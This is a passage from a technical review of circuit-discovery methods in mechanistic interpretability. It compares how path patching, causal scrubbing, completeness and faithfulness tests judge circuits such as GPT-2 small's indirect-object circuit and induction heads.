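Backward tracing can miss an important component without measuring it. Suppose an early head sends information to ten later heads, each of which affects the logit difference by 2%. With a cut-off of 3%, the researcher discards all ten. The early head may account for 20% of the behaviour through them, but the researcher never tests it because none of its receivers is in the circuit. Ordinary activation patching would reveal this head by corrupting its output everywhere and measuring the full 20% effect. Activation patching is therefore a useful check on a finished trace, although it wouldn't show which paths are missing.

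A researcher can cause the same kind of loss by tracing only one of a receiver's inputs. Wang and colleagues found head 0.10 only because they traced the keys of the S-Inhibition Heads as well as the values. In their later tests, the circuit still had a logit difference of 1.66 with the two main Duplicate Token Heads disabled, but only 0.60 with head 0.10 disabled as well. If they had traced only the values, the circuit would have lacked this head and given the wrong logit difference when the other two were disabled.

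The published trace may have similar gaps elsewhere. Wang and colleagues don't describe any sweep that uses the Negative or Backup Name Mover Heads as receivers, so the trace could be missing components that act mainly through those heads.

Tracing only attention heads excludes the MLPs. The model can still do the indirect-object task when any one of the eleven later MLPs is disabled, but disabling all eleven lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name. This doesn't show that these MLPs do anything specific to the task, since a model without eleven of its twelve MLPs may fail at almost everything.

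*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) presents DiscoGP, an automated method that can select MLPs as well as heads. On the indirect-object task, it kept all twelve MLPs and more early-layer heads than previous circuits had. Yu and colleagues conclude that earlier work neglected important parts of the model. DiscoGP may exaggerate how much was neglected, because it sets everything outside the circuit to zero and so may keep some MLPs only because later components rely on their constant output.

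### Completeness tests on the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness by disabling the same set of heads in both the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. They first tried ten random sets and each named group of heads. The results differed little, which suggested that the circuit was complete.

Wang and colleagues then searched for sets of heads that would produce a large gap. Starting with an empty set, a program repeatedly picked a few heads at random and added the one that increased the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference of 3.56. One set contained two Name Mover Heads, a Previous Token Head, an Induction Head and a fuzzy Induction Head. The sets mixed heads from different groups, and the researchers could not work out from them what the circuit lacks.

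A smaller, naive circuit of 13 heads leaves out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's is 0.46 away, so the smaller circuit is better by faithfulness alone. This is probably partly because its omissions offset one another, since leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference and leaving out the backup heads lowers it.

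When Wang and colleagues disabled random sets or whole groups of heads, the model performed much better than the naive circuit. The 26-head circuit stayed closer to the model in these tests. But the targeted search found similarly large gaps between each circuit and the model, so adding 13 heads improved completeness only on the easier tests.

The appendix contains another sign that the 26 heads don't capture all of the compensation. Disabling the three Name Mover Heads lowers the circuit's logit difference by 19%, from 2.62 to 2.11, compared with 5% in the full model. Gong and colleagues later measured this mismatch directly by disabling the Name Mover Heads in the full model and in several circuits, and comparing how far the logit difference fell in each.

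| Circuit | Difference from the model's response |
|---|---|
| Without the backup heads | 0.47 |
| Published circuit, with the backup heads | 0.30 |
| Without them, plus the eight heads whose effect grew most | 0.24 |
| Without them, plus the eight heads with the largest effect after the ablation | 0.18 |
| Without them, plus eight random heads | 0.50 |

Adding the known backup heads closes only about a third of the gap. Adding the eight heads whose effect grew most closes slightly more, but the difference is small relative to the variation between runs. The heads that leave the smallest gap aren't necessarily the right ones. When Gong and colleagues disabled the eight heads with the largest effect after the ablation, the result was much less like disabling the known backups, and the model's predictions on unrelated text changed about three times as much as when they disabled the eight whose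 effect grew most. The heads with the largest effect seem to be important for many things, so they can reproduce the size of the response without being the specific backups.

### Running the model without its circuit

Researchers can also look for missing parts by removing the circuit and testing what remains. If the rest of the model can still do the task, the circuit must have left out parts that can do it on their own. Yu and colleagues use this complement test instead of the search over subsets, which they consider unreliable because researchers can sample only a few. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also measures the model's accuracy with only the edges that a circuit left out.

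Yu and colleagues report that the model still performs adequately after they remove circuits found by patching, and they conclude that these circuits lack essential components. Their results for ACDC, an automated pruning program, and for the version of DiscoGP that prunes only edges give this claim uneven support. Both methods kept about 3% of the edges.

| Task | Method | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
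|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | ACDC | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Grammatical agreement | DiscoGP | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Indirect object | ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Indirect object | DiscoGP | 100% | 57.5% |
| Factual questions | ACDC | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Factual questions | DiscoGP | 96.6% | 0.3% |

The indirect-object task is a choice between two names, so 50.6% is about what guessing would produce. The model without the ACDC circuit can't do this task, and the model without the DiscoGP circuit does a little better. The agreement task supports the claim most strongly, but it is also a choice between two words, such as "themselves" and "herself". An accuracy of 54.6% is close to guessing, and 21.0% means that the model usually picks the wrong word.

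The low accuracy of the ACDC circuits on their own is better evidence that they are incomplete than the complement test, which runs the model without the circuit. On the indirect-object task, neither the circuit nor the rest of the model performs much above chance, so the model seems to need parts from both. The complement test can't show by itself that a circuit is missing parts, because the model fails when any necessary part is removed, even if the circuit lacks others.

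The complement test can also miss redundancy. Suppose head A feeds heads B and C, and either B or C is enough to produce the answer. A researcher finds only A and B. Removing this circuit also cuts off C's input, so the model fails and the circuit passes the test. The completeness test of Wang and colleagues would reveal the omission when $K = \{B\}$ is removed from both the circuit and the model, because the circuit would fail while the model would still answer through C.

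### When part of the mechanism is enough

An incomplete circuit can still be useful to someone who only wants to change the model's behavior. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms, such as "are" after "The parents", and found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice. With about 200, the circuit reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and disabling those neurons removed nearly all of the preference that depends on MLPs. The attention heads kept running in both tests, so these neurons are not the whole mechanism.

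The indirect-object circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict the model's mistakes on sentences that repeat both names, although their tests had shown that the circuit was incomplete.

How much an omission matters depends on what the circuit is used for. A circuit without the backup heads can still show which heads normally copy the name. But it would mislead someone who wants to stop the model from naming the indirect object, because disabling the three Name Mover Heads would barely affect that behavior.

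## What happens when a set of paths is tested as a whole?

A researcher who traces a circuit measures connections one at a time but discards many at once, and the separate scores don't measure the combined effect of removing them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching so that one experiment can test the whole selection. The researcher's hypothesis is a list of the paths from input to output that matter for a behaviour. These paths receive the clean prompt, while every other path receives the corrupted one. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same.

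A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues cites this work for path patching but describes only the single-edge measurement, so the term can refer to either experiment.

### One input for each path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the method with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Written out in full, the network computes

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

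The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path. One path goes through both layers, one only through $f_1$, one only through $f_0$, and one skips both. In the ordinary graph these paths share components, so corrupting the input to $f_0$ affects two of them. The researchers therefore copy every component whose output goes to more than one place, until each path has its own copy of the input. The graph is now a tree, which computes

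$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four places hold the same input, the tree gives exactly the original output. The researcher tests whether the path through both layers is unimportant by putting the corrupted input into $x_3$ and the clean input into the other three.

For example, suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ squares its input, the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. The original output is $3^2 + 2 + 1 = 12$. Corrupting $x_3$ lowers it to 4, a loss of 8, and corrupting $x_2$ lowers it to 7, a loss of 5. Corrupting both lowers it to 3, a loss of 9 rather than the 13 that the separate losses add up to. A researcher who wants to discard both paths therefore has to corrupt them together to get the right figure.

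A deep network has far too many paths to run one by one, but copies of a component that receive the same input produce the same output, so a program can compute that output once and reuse it.

All the unimportant paths receive the same corrupted prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of three components that compute the same thing, followed by one that averages their outputs. If all three receive the same corrupted prompt, the average is a value the model would produce on that prompt, but if each receives a different one, the average is a mixture that the model might never produce.

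This choice also means that paths that cancel each other can count as unimportant when tested together. Suppose $f_0$ erases its input $x$ from the running sum by outputting $-x$. Corrupting either the direct path or the path through $f_0$ alone changes the output, but corrupting both doesn't. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider it right to leave out such a pair, as long as the claim covers only prompts on which the two paths cancel.

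*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks a model's weight matrices into components, sets a stricter standard. Any partial removal of the unimportant components must leave the output intact, not just the removal of all of them at once. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers sample some at random and use gradients to search for the most damaging ones. The cancelling pair would fail this test. This standard seems better for anyone who plans to edit the model, because an edit could remove only one member of the pair.

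### Turning the result into a percentage

Write $x_r$ for the clean input, $x_c$ for the corrupted one, and $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ for the output when only the paths in hypothesis $H$ receive the clean input. With $\delta$ as a measure of how much two outputs differ, the average unexplained effect is

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = E[\delta(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c))]$$

The average total effect is the difference when every path receives the corrupted input:

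$$\mathrm{ATE} = E[\delta(G(x_r),\, G(x_c))]$$

The proportion explained is $1 - \mathrm{AUE}/\mathrm{ATE}$. It is 100% if the hypothesis includes every path and 0% if it includes none.

The score falls below 0% when corrupting some of the paths changes the output more than corrupting all of them. Suppose one head adds 4 to the logit difference, another subtracts 3, and both contribute nothing on the corrupted prompt. The model's logit difference is 1, so the total effect is 1. If a hypothesis includes only the first head, the second is corrupted and the logit difference rises to 4. The unexplained effect is 3, so the proportion explained is −200%. A circuit therefore gets a lower score if it exaggerates the model's preference.

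A weak baseline can make a poor hypothesis look good. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues often measure the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If a model is nearly always right and very confident, corrupting everything makes it confidently wrong, and the total effect becomes very large. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, and its loss is 0.1 on clean prompts, 10 with everything corrupted, and 1.1 when only the listed paths are clean. The proportion explained is 90%. But giving each answer a probability of 50% would produce a loss of 0.69, so the listed paths do worse than guessing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using guessing as the baseline in such cases, which would give a score of about −70%.

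### An account of induction with too few paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to check the textbook explanation of Induction Heads, which Elhage and colleagues published in 2021. In the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the name "Nathan" is split into the tokens "N" and "athan". As in the indirect-object circuit, a Previous Token Head causes the Induction Head at the second "N" to attend to "athan", which the Induction Head then copies.

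The researchers studied a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as the Previous Token Head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as Induction Heads. They measured the loss at each of the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts, and took the corrupted input from another randomly chosen text. For the baseline, they corrupted all paths through the two Induction Heads, which changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token. A hypothesis that scores 0% is therefore no better than assuming these heads don't matter.

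The textbook account restricts each of the heads' three inputs. The researchers tested each restriction on its own, then all three together.

| Input to the Induction Heads | Paths kept clean in the textbook account | Explained | Explained after the first revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | From "athan", directly | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | From the second "N", directly | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | Through the Previous Token Head | 53.3% | 55.8% |
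| All three | All of the above | 28.2% | 48.6% |

(Another table in the paper gives 53.5% for the key.) The complete textbook account explains only about 28% of what the Induction Heads do, although each part alone explains about half or more. This couldn't have been predicted from the separate results, since their shortfalls add up to 134 percentage points, while the combined shortfall is 72.

For the first revision, the researchers noticed that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. Such a head outputs a transformed copy of the current token, which the Induction Heads could have learned to use along with the original. So the researchers added eight paths each to the value and the query, one through each first-layer head. For the key, they allowed all eight heads to pass on the token before "athan" but no earlier tokens.

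The key score hardly improved, which suggested that the excluded tokens matter. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so the Induction Heads might be matching a sequence of tokens instead of just one. The combined score rose from 48.6% to 55.2% when the researchers let the query and the key depend on the last three tokens, the shortest window that worked well.

Two papers from 2026 support this revision. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* describes small transformers trained on artificial sequences, in which one first-layer head copies the previous token and another copies the one before that. A later head attends to positions where the preceding context matches the current context. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that a token after a two-token match draws more than twice as much attention as one after a single-token match, and one after a three-token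 match draws even more.

### Finding the missing paths on single prompts

Nearly half of the effect was still unexplained. To find out where the hypothesis failed, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens in a single text, a method they call path patching attribution. They kept the clean text $x_r$ and its next token $y_r$ fixed, drew many corrupted texts, and averaged the change in the loss $L$:

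$$E_{x_c}[L(G_H(x_r, x_c), y_r) - L(G(x_r), y_r)]$$

This formula has no absolute value, so a positive result means the discarded paths were helping with that token, and a negative result means they were hurting.

One test, on a newspaper article about the musician Jon Batiste, corrupted only the paths through head 1.5 that the hypothesis left out. The loss tended to rise on tokens that had appeared before, such as "Bat" and "Newport", but it fell on "Jazz" in "Newport Jazz Festival". The article had just mentioned the "Newport Folk Festival", so the intact model predicted "Folk" after the second "Newport". The patched model was less prone to this mistake.

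The researchers proposed that head 1.5 also does something simpler, which they call parroting. In parroting, once certain tokens have appeared, especially unusual names, the head makes the model more likely to predict them again, whatever the current token is. The head's attention patterns fit this idea, since in one text it repeatedly attends to words such as "Brazil" and "UFC".

They also compared tokens where induction should help with tokens that merely repeat an uncommon earlier one.

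| Tokens | Unexplained effect | Total effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.244 | 0.432 | 43.5% |
| Induction should help | 0.219 | 0.907 | 75.9% |
| Uncommon repeats | 0.777 | 1.444 | 46.2% |

The last column follows from the other two. The hypothesis works much better where induction helps. Repeated tokens stand out only in the absolute size of the error, since the proportion explained is just slightly higher for them than for all tokens. The figures for all tokens conflict with the 55.2% and the baseline of 0.702 reported earlier, perhaps because this comparison covers only head 1.5.

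For parroting, head 1.5 has to recognise the token that it is about to copy. The researchers added a modest number of paths, which carry this token to the head's key, and the proportion explained rose to 73.5%. This is 45.3 percentage points more than the textbook account explained. The increase shows that the added paths matter, but not that parroting is the reason, since any other use the head makes of the same information would also raise the score. The attention patterns are better evidence that the head uses these paths for parroting.

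### Which heads use the number?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested sets of heads in GPT-2 small to find which heads use the particular number in a prompt to predict the next one. They used the prompts described earlier, in which "The organization estimates that" precedes a number and a hyphen. They replaced each head's output with its output on the same sentence with a different number, and ranked the 144 heads by how much this changed the model's predictions. They then built up a hypothesis by adding heads in that order. All MLPs kept running.

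The score rose from 72.8% with only heads 9.1 and 8.8 on the list to 98.0% with eight heads. Head 9.1 also belongs to Hanna and colleagues' greater-than circuit, which makes sense because both tasks depend on a number earlier in the sentence.

The 98% score for the eight heads applies only to how the model's predictions depend on which number is in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in this way, the model still predicted a number 88.1% of the time, the same as the intact model. The heads that recognise that a number is present could therefore all be missing from the list without affecting the score.

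Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues regard adding heads in order as only a crude starting point for better hypotheses.

### Testing what the parts compute

Even a perfect score in such a test shows only where in the model a behaviour is produced. If a hypothesis includes a path from "N" to a head, the head receives its normal input along that path, and the test doesn't check what the head does with it. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) describes a more general test that also covers what each part computes. Path patching is the special case in which the researcher makes no claim about what the parts compute.

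Suppose a model receives three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher believes that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second and component D combines the results. Path patching replaces only what supposedly doesn't matter, such as the third number. Causal scrubbing also replaces the outputs of the parts that do matter, using other inputs on which those parts should give the same result. For example, the first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's output on the second input should be able to replace its output on the first. If A instead passes on the exact number and the model uses it, this replacement will change the answer. Path patching would leave A with its original 5 and miss the error.

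The procedure works backwards from the output and draws new inputs for each component it reaches, so one run can combine many inputs, whereas path patching needs only two. In a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, testing the most detailed hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs. The Redwood team claimed that some heads check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, and that another head checks whether a parenthesis ever closes before it opens. The hypothesis scored 88% when it spelled out how the model does the first check, 84% when it spelled out the second, and 72% when it spelled out both. A more detailed explanation allows more replacements and so has more ways to fail, so it is misleading to compare its score with that of a vaguer one.

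The companion post *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the textbook account of induction on what seems to be the same two-layer model, since the description matches, including the numbers of the Previous Token Head and the two Induction Heads. Its claims are mostly about which paths matter, so the experiment closely resembles the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

| Restriction | Path patching, all tokens | Causal scrubbing, tokens where induction tends to help |
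|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 90% |
| Query | 48.7% | 51% |
| Key | 53.3% | 79% |
| All three | 28.2% | 35% |
| After the revisions | 73.5% | 86% to 91% |

Both studies found that the textbook account leaves out most of the effect, and both improved the account by adding same-position paths and a three-token window. This result didn't much surprise the Redwood team, and some researchers who had worked on an earlier paper on induction heads had guessed a similarly low figure when the team asked them.

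The higher scores in the last column don't show that the team had a better explanation. The team chose tokens after which induction is often useful, and reported lower scores on all tokens. They also compared average losses, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Their restriction on the key was tighter, since the Previous Token Head could pass on only the token immediately before, yet the score was 79% against 53.3%.

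### The indirect-object circuit under the same test

Variengien later applied causal scrubbing to the 26-head indirect-object circuit. The circuit kept 50% of the model's logit difference, compared with 87% in the published faithfulness test. It kept 22% in a stricter version of the scrubbing test that also restricted the paths through MLPs.

He gives two reasons for the difference. He filled the discarded paths with values from other prompts instead of averages, which did more damage here. He also kept only the connections in the published diagram, whereas the original test kept the heads and therefore every connection between them. For example, if a diagram shows head A feeding B and B feeding C, a test that keeps all three heads also keeps the direct connection from A to C. If the model relies on that connection, only the test of paths will show that the diagram lacks it.

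Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. The logit difference also varied greatly across his 100 prompts. It averaged 1.85 with a standard deviation of 2.13, so if the values were roughly normally distributed, the circuit would have given the wrong name a higher logit on about a fifth of the prompts.

Few explanations do well on this test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits from models trained to be easier to understand, but even these are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early results, meeting just one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder than passing a test based on mean ablation.

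It is also unclear how good a score has to be. Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored *Causal Scrubbing*, wrote some months later that he didn't know whether numbers like 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. He proposed judging explanations by their uses, such as whether they help someone find inputs that make the model fail. That seems right for deciding whether an explanation is good enough. The percentage is still useful for comparing two hypotheses about the same model on the same prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it this way to revise the induction account.

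### What a good average can hide

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) constructed cases in which a false hypothesis gets a perfect score. In one, a model adds up a list of numbers that always ends in 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Replacing that number at random leaves the error at 2 in half the cases, lowers it to 0 in a quarter and raises it to 4 in the other quarter. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%.

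The measure that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer would reveal this mistake, because it averages the size of the change on each input, which gives 1 here instead of 0. They point out that the same kind of cancellation can affect the faithfulness measure of Wang and colleagues, which compares two averages.

Cancellation can be useful when the researcher wants to ignore a general bias in the model. If half the prompts are about which of two animals is bigger and the other half are about which is smaller, a bias toward common animal names helps on one half and hurts on the other. Comparing the averages removes this bias from the result, but it can also hide a real error in the hypothesis.

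Even when the effect is measured on each input separately, a large failure on a few prompts barely changes the average. If a hypothesis is exactly right on 99 prompts but testing it changes the logit difference by 5 on the hundredth, the average unexplained effect is only 0.05. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the model may use a different mechanism on such prompts, which a researcher should then study separately.

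Several studies from 2026 suggest that this happens often. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and found that different templates for the same task led to different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticizes the usual procedure for returning one circuit per dataset without checking whether the model handles all the examples the same way. But two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, 2026) traced separate circuits for inputs of different frequency and found that the edges most of them shared recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest models. To show that there are two mechanisms, a researcher therefore has to test each circuit on the other's prompts as well as compare the diagrams.

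A low unexplained effect doesn't mean that the list of paths is complete, and neither does a good faithfulness score. If a behaviour depends on a majority vote among five identical components, a hypothesis that lists any three of them has an unexplained effect of zero, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would by default prefer it to the full list.

One suggestion is to report the largest unexplained effect instead of the average when rare failures matter. But researchers can only calculate this for the prompts they test, and a random sample may miss the prompts on which the hypothesis fails.

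## Why can an over-pruned circuit still score well?

Suppose three heads add 3, 2 and −2 to the logit difference, so the model's total is 3. A circuit that keeps only the first head also has a logit difference of 3, so its faithfulness is 100%, although it omits two heads whose effects are each two thirds as large as the total. Adding the second head raises the logit difference to 5, or 167% of the model's, so the score gets worse even though that head contributes to the model's output. A researcher choosing between these two circuits by score would therefore keep only the first head.

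The completeness test wouldn't detect this omission. Disabling the first head leaves the circuit at 0, and the model also drops to 0 because the other two heads still cancel. The individual scores from path patching would reveal it, since corrupting the second head alone lowers the model's logit difference from 3 to 1. But these scores only help when the effects are large. If twenty edges each add 0.1 and twenty others each subtract 0.1, a cut-off of 0.15 removes all forty, and faithfulness doesn't change.

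The omission shows up on prompts where the effects don't cancel. If the third head is inactive on some sentences, the model's logit difference there is 5, while the circuit's is still 3. A researcher who tests only the original kind of sentence will miss this gap.

### One circuit, many scores

A faithfulness test switches off everything outside the circuit, and researchers do this in different ways. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, changing only the test.

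Wang and colleagues got the original score of 87% by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with an average over about seven sentences per template. They also let each head in the circuit act only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. The table shows how the score changed when Miller and colleagues varied one choice at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
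|---|---|
| Switch off every edge outside the circuit, not every head | Much higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, but not significantly so when switching off edges |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Take the averages over more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the wrong name first | Higher than with the right name first |
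| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The published circuit is a list of edges at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested exactly those edges at those positions, the median score was well over 100%. They point out that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in the circuit if they had seen such a score, and might have included different edges.

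The order of averaging and dividing matters because the model's logit difference is close to zero on some prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average by the model's, which gives 85% here. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. A reader can't tell from either figure that the circuit's logit difference is 1 too low on the first prompt and 0.4 too high on the second.

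Miller and colleagues found scores of tens of thousands of percent on a few real prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts still spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, so they recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

### Testing heads when the claim is about edges

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by switching off whole heads, which leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place. Miller and colleagues call this node ablation. For example, ten heads in ten different layers form 45 pairs, which makes 135 edges when queries, keys and values have separate edges. If the researcher's diagram shows 15 of those edges, node ablation also leaves the other 120 in place.

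The score therefore depends only on which heads are in the diagram, and erasing all the arrows between them wouldn't change it. This is why node ablation can't reveal a missing edge between two heads that are both in the circuit.

Edge ablation replaces the signals carried by the 120 edges missing from the diagram. The score falls if those edges helped produce the right answer and rises if they hindered it. For the indirect-object circuit it rose, which suggests that the missing edges lower the logit difference on balance, and that the circuit favors the right answer too strongly without them.

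Variengien's causal scrubbing test also kept only the connections in the diagram, but the circuit scored 50%. He tested whole paths and filled the discarded ones with values from other prompts, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A percentage is hard to interpret without a description of the test that produced it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much node ablation can inflate a circuit's score on a different task, copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They kept only the edges that an automated program had selected under every condition they tried, which left out many edges the models needed. Accuracy was between 12% and 62%, depending on the model, when only these edges carried clean values, and between 51% and 99% when every outgoing edge from the same components did. The difference was largest in Pythia-1.4b, the biggest of their five models, at 85 percentage points.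 A badly over-pruned list of edges can therefore look almost perfect if the researcher tests only the components it connects.

Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the same level of detail as the researcher's description of it. If the claim is about edges, the test should remove edges, and if it is about particular token positions, the test should distinguish those positions from others.

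### When is an edge missing?

The docstring circuit also gets different scores from different tests. Heimersheim and Janiak evaluated it by replacing whole heads with values from another prompt. Miller and colleagues think Heimersheim and Janiak would have trusted their circuit much less if they had replaced edges with those values, and perhaps more if they had replaced edges with averages. Scores were low when the test limited the circuit to the token positions in the diagram, which suggests that some of the circuit's important computation happens at positions the diagram leaves out.

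A third circuit comes from Pythia-2.8b, which has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The corrupted prompt names an athlete from a different sport. Replacing every activation in the model with its average leaves about a third of answers correct, the same as guessing. Replacing them with values from the corrupted prompt leaves 0% correct, because those values carry information about the wrong sport. The circuit also scores 0% with corrupted values, but far more with averages. This doesn't refute the researchers who proposed it, because they were looking for where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have the full circuit.

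Even in a model whose algorithm is known, the right circuit can depend on the test. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a short program. At each token, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. The model uses one of its edges only to get each token's position in the sequence. Replacing that edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so the edge looks superfluous. Replacing the value with zero removes the positions, and the model fails.

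Leaving this edge out is over-pruning if keeping track of positions is part of the behaviour, but not if the researcher takes the positions for granted. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if the researcher is interested only in which name the model outputs.

### Prompts on which an edge has nothing to do

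An edge can also seem unimportant because the test sentences never require it. Suppose an edge signals whether "Mary" has appeared twice. Mary appears only once in the standard indirect-object sentences, and no name is repeated in the corrupted ones. The edge carries the same signal in both cases, so patching it has no effect and the researcher discards it. Removing the edge doesn't lower the circuit's score, because the score comes from the same kind of sentence.

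The sentences that repeat both names, on which GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 23% of the time, can be used to find such edges. Wang and colleagues ran only the full model on them. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the model and the circuit on similar sentences. They used 200 prompts of each of three kinds: the standard sentence, a version with an added remark that Mary was happy (so both names appear twice), and a version that mentions Mary once more.

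| Sentences | Model | Published circuit | Circuit with edges restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

Repeating a name makes the task harder for the model but barely affects the circuit. When Mary is mentioned three times, the model gives the right name about three times the probability of the wrong one, while the circuit gives it about 24 times. Faithfulness, measured by logit difference, is 90% on standard sentences and 259% on these.

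The published circuit does better because it has no paths from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repeated names. The test replaces everything on those paths with averages, so the only repeated name these heads can detect is John, which is always the wrong answer. In the circuit, head 8.6, which normally steers attention away from John, attends to the second "John" more than twice as much as to the second "Mary". In the full model, the heads that detect repeated names receive information about both, and head 8.6 then attends about equally to the two.

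Nainani and colleagues restored these paths by adding 10 edges to the original 110, or 20 when Mary appears three times. This narrowed the gap between the circuit and the model from 1.95 to 0.25 with three mentions, but only from 0.60 to 0.50 with two. With two mentions, the circuit also went from overconfident to underconfident. Other parts of the circuit are probably still missing or wrong.

They also found that both the model and the expanded circuit did better when Mary came before John, a difference that averaging over both orders hides. They traced the difference to head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

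Nainani and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion because the new circuits reuse all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the old one. This is good evidence that Wang and colleagues identified real parts of the mechanism. But the result also shows that the original circuit lacked edges the model uses to handle a slightly different sentence. These edges do almost nothing on the standard sentences, so including them would have violated minimality. Omitting them is a mistake only if someone uses the diagram to explain how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in general, and many readers would use it that way.

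### Seventy-five circuits for one task

If the choice of prompts affects which edges look useful, different prompts for the same task should produce different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with their copying task. Each sequence contains five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. The corrupted version replaces the second copy of the five tokens with random ones.

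The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They formed four groups from rare to common, plus a mixed group, and drew three separate samples from each. For every sample, the ACDC program found a circuit in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. The researchers measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

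| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same frequency group | Overlap, different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 38.5% | 36.6% |

Token frequency has a small effect. Overlap is higher within a group than across groups in all five models, but most of the variation appears even between samples from the same group. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three samples from a group. A researcher who traced one circuit from one sample could not tell which edges these were.

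Every circuit nevertheless performed better than 100 random sets with the same number of edges. A random set would beat 100 others only about 1% of the time, so the program's choice of edges was clearly better than chance. However, this test is easy to pass, because the random edges don't have to connect to one another and most of them probably aren't on any complete path through the model. In Pythia-1.4b, where the circuits keep about 2.8% of the edges, a random set of that size has only about a 1 in 46,000 chance of containing any particular chain of three edges.

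Even a circuit that lacks much of the mechanism would probably beat random sets of edges. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of how language models rate texts, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) found that random edges recovered almost nothing for any of 25 combinations of model and task. Beating random edges therefore shows that a circuit contains something useful but gives little evidence about what it leaves out.

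### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used a harder comparison. They built random circuits of various sizes from complete paths between the input and the output. Even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges were usually less faithful than the published indirect-object and greater-than circuits, because removing a random tenth of the edges often removes something essential.

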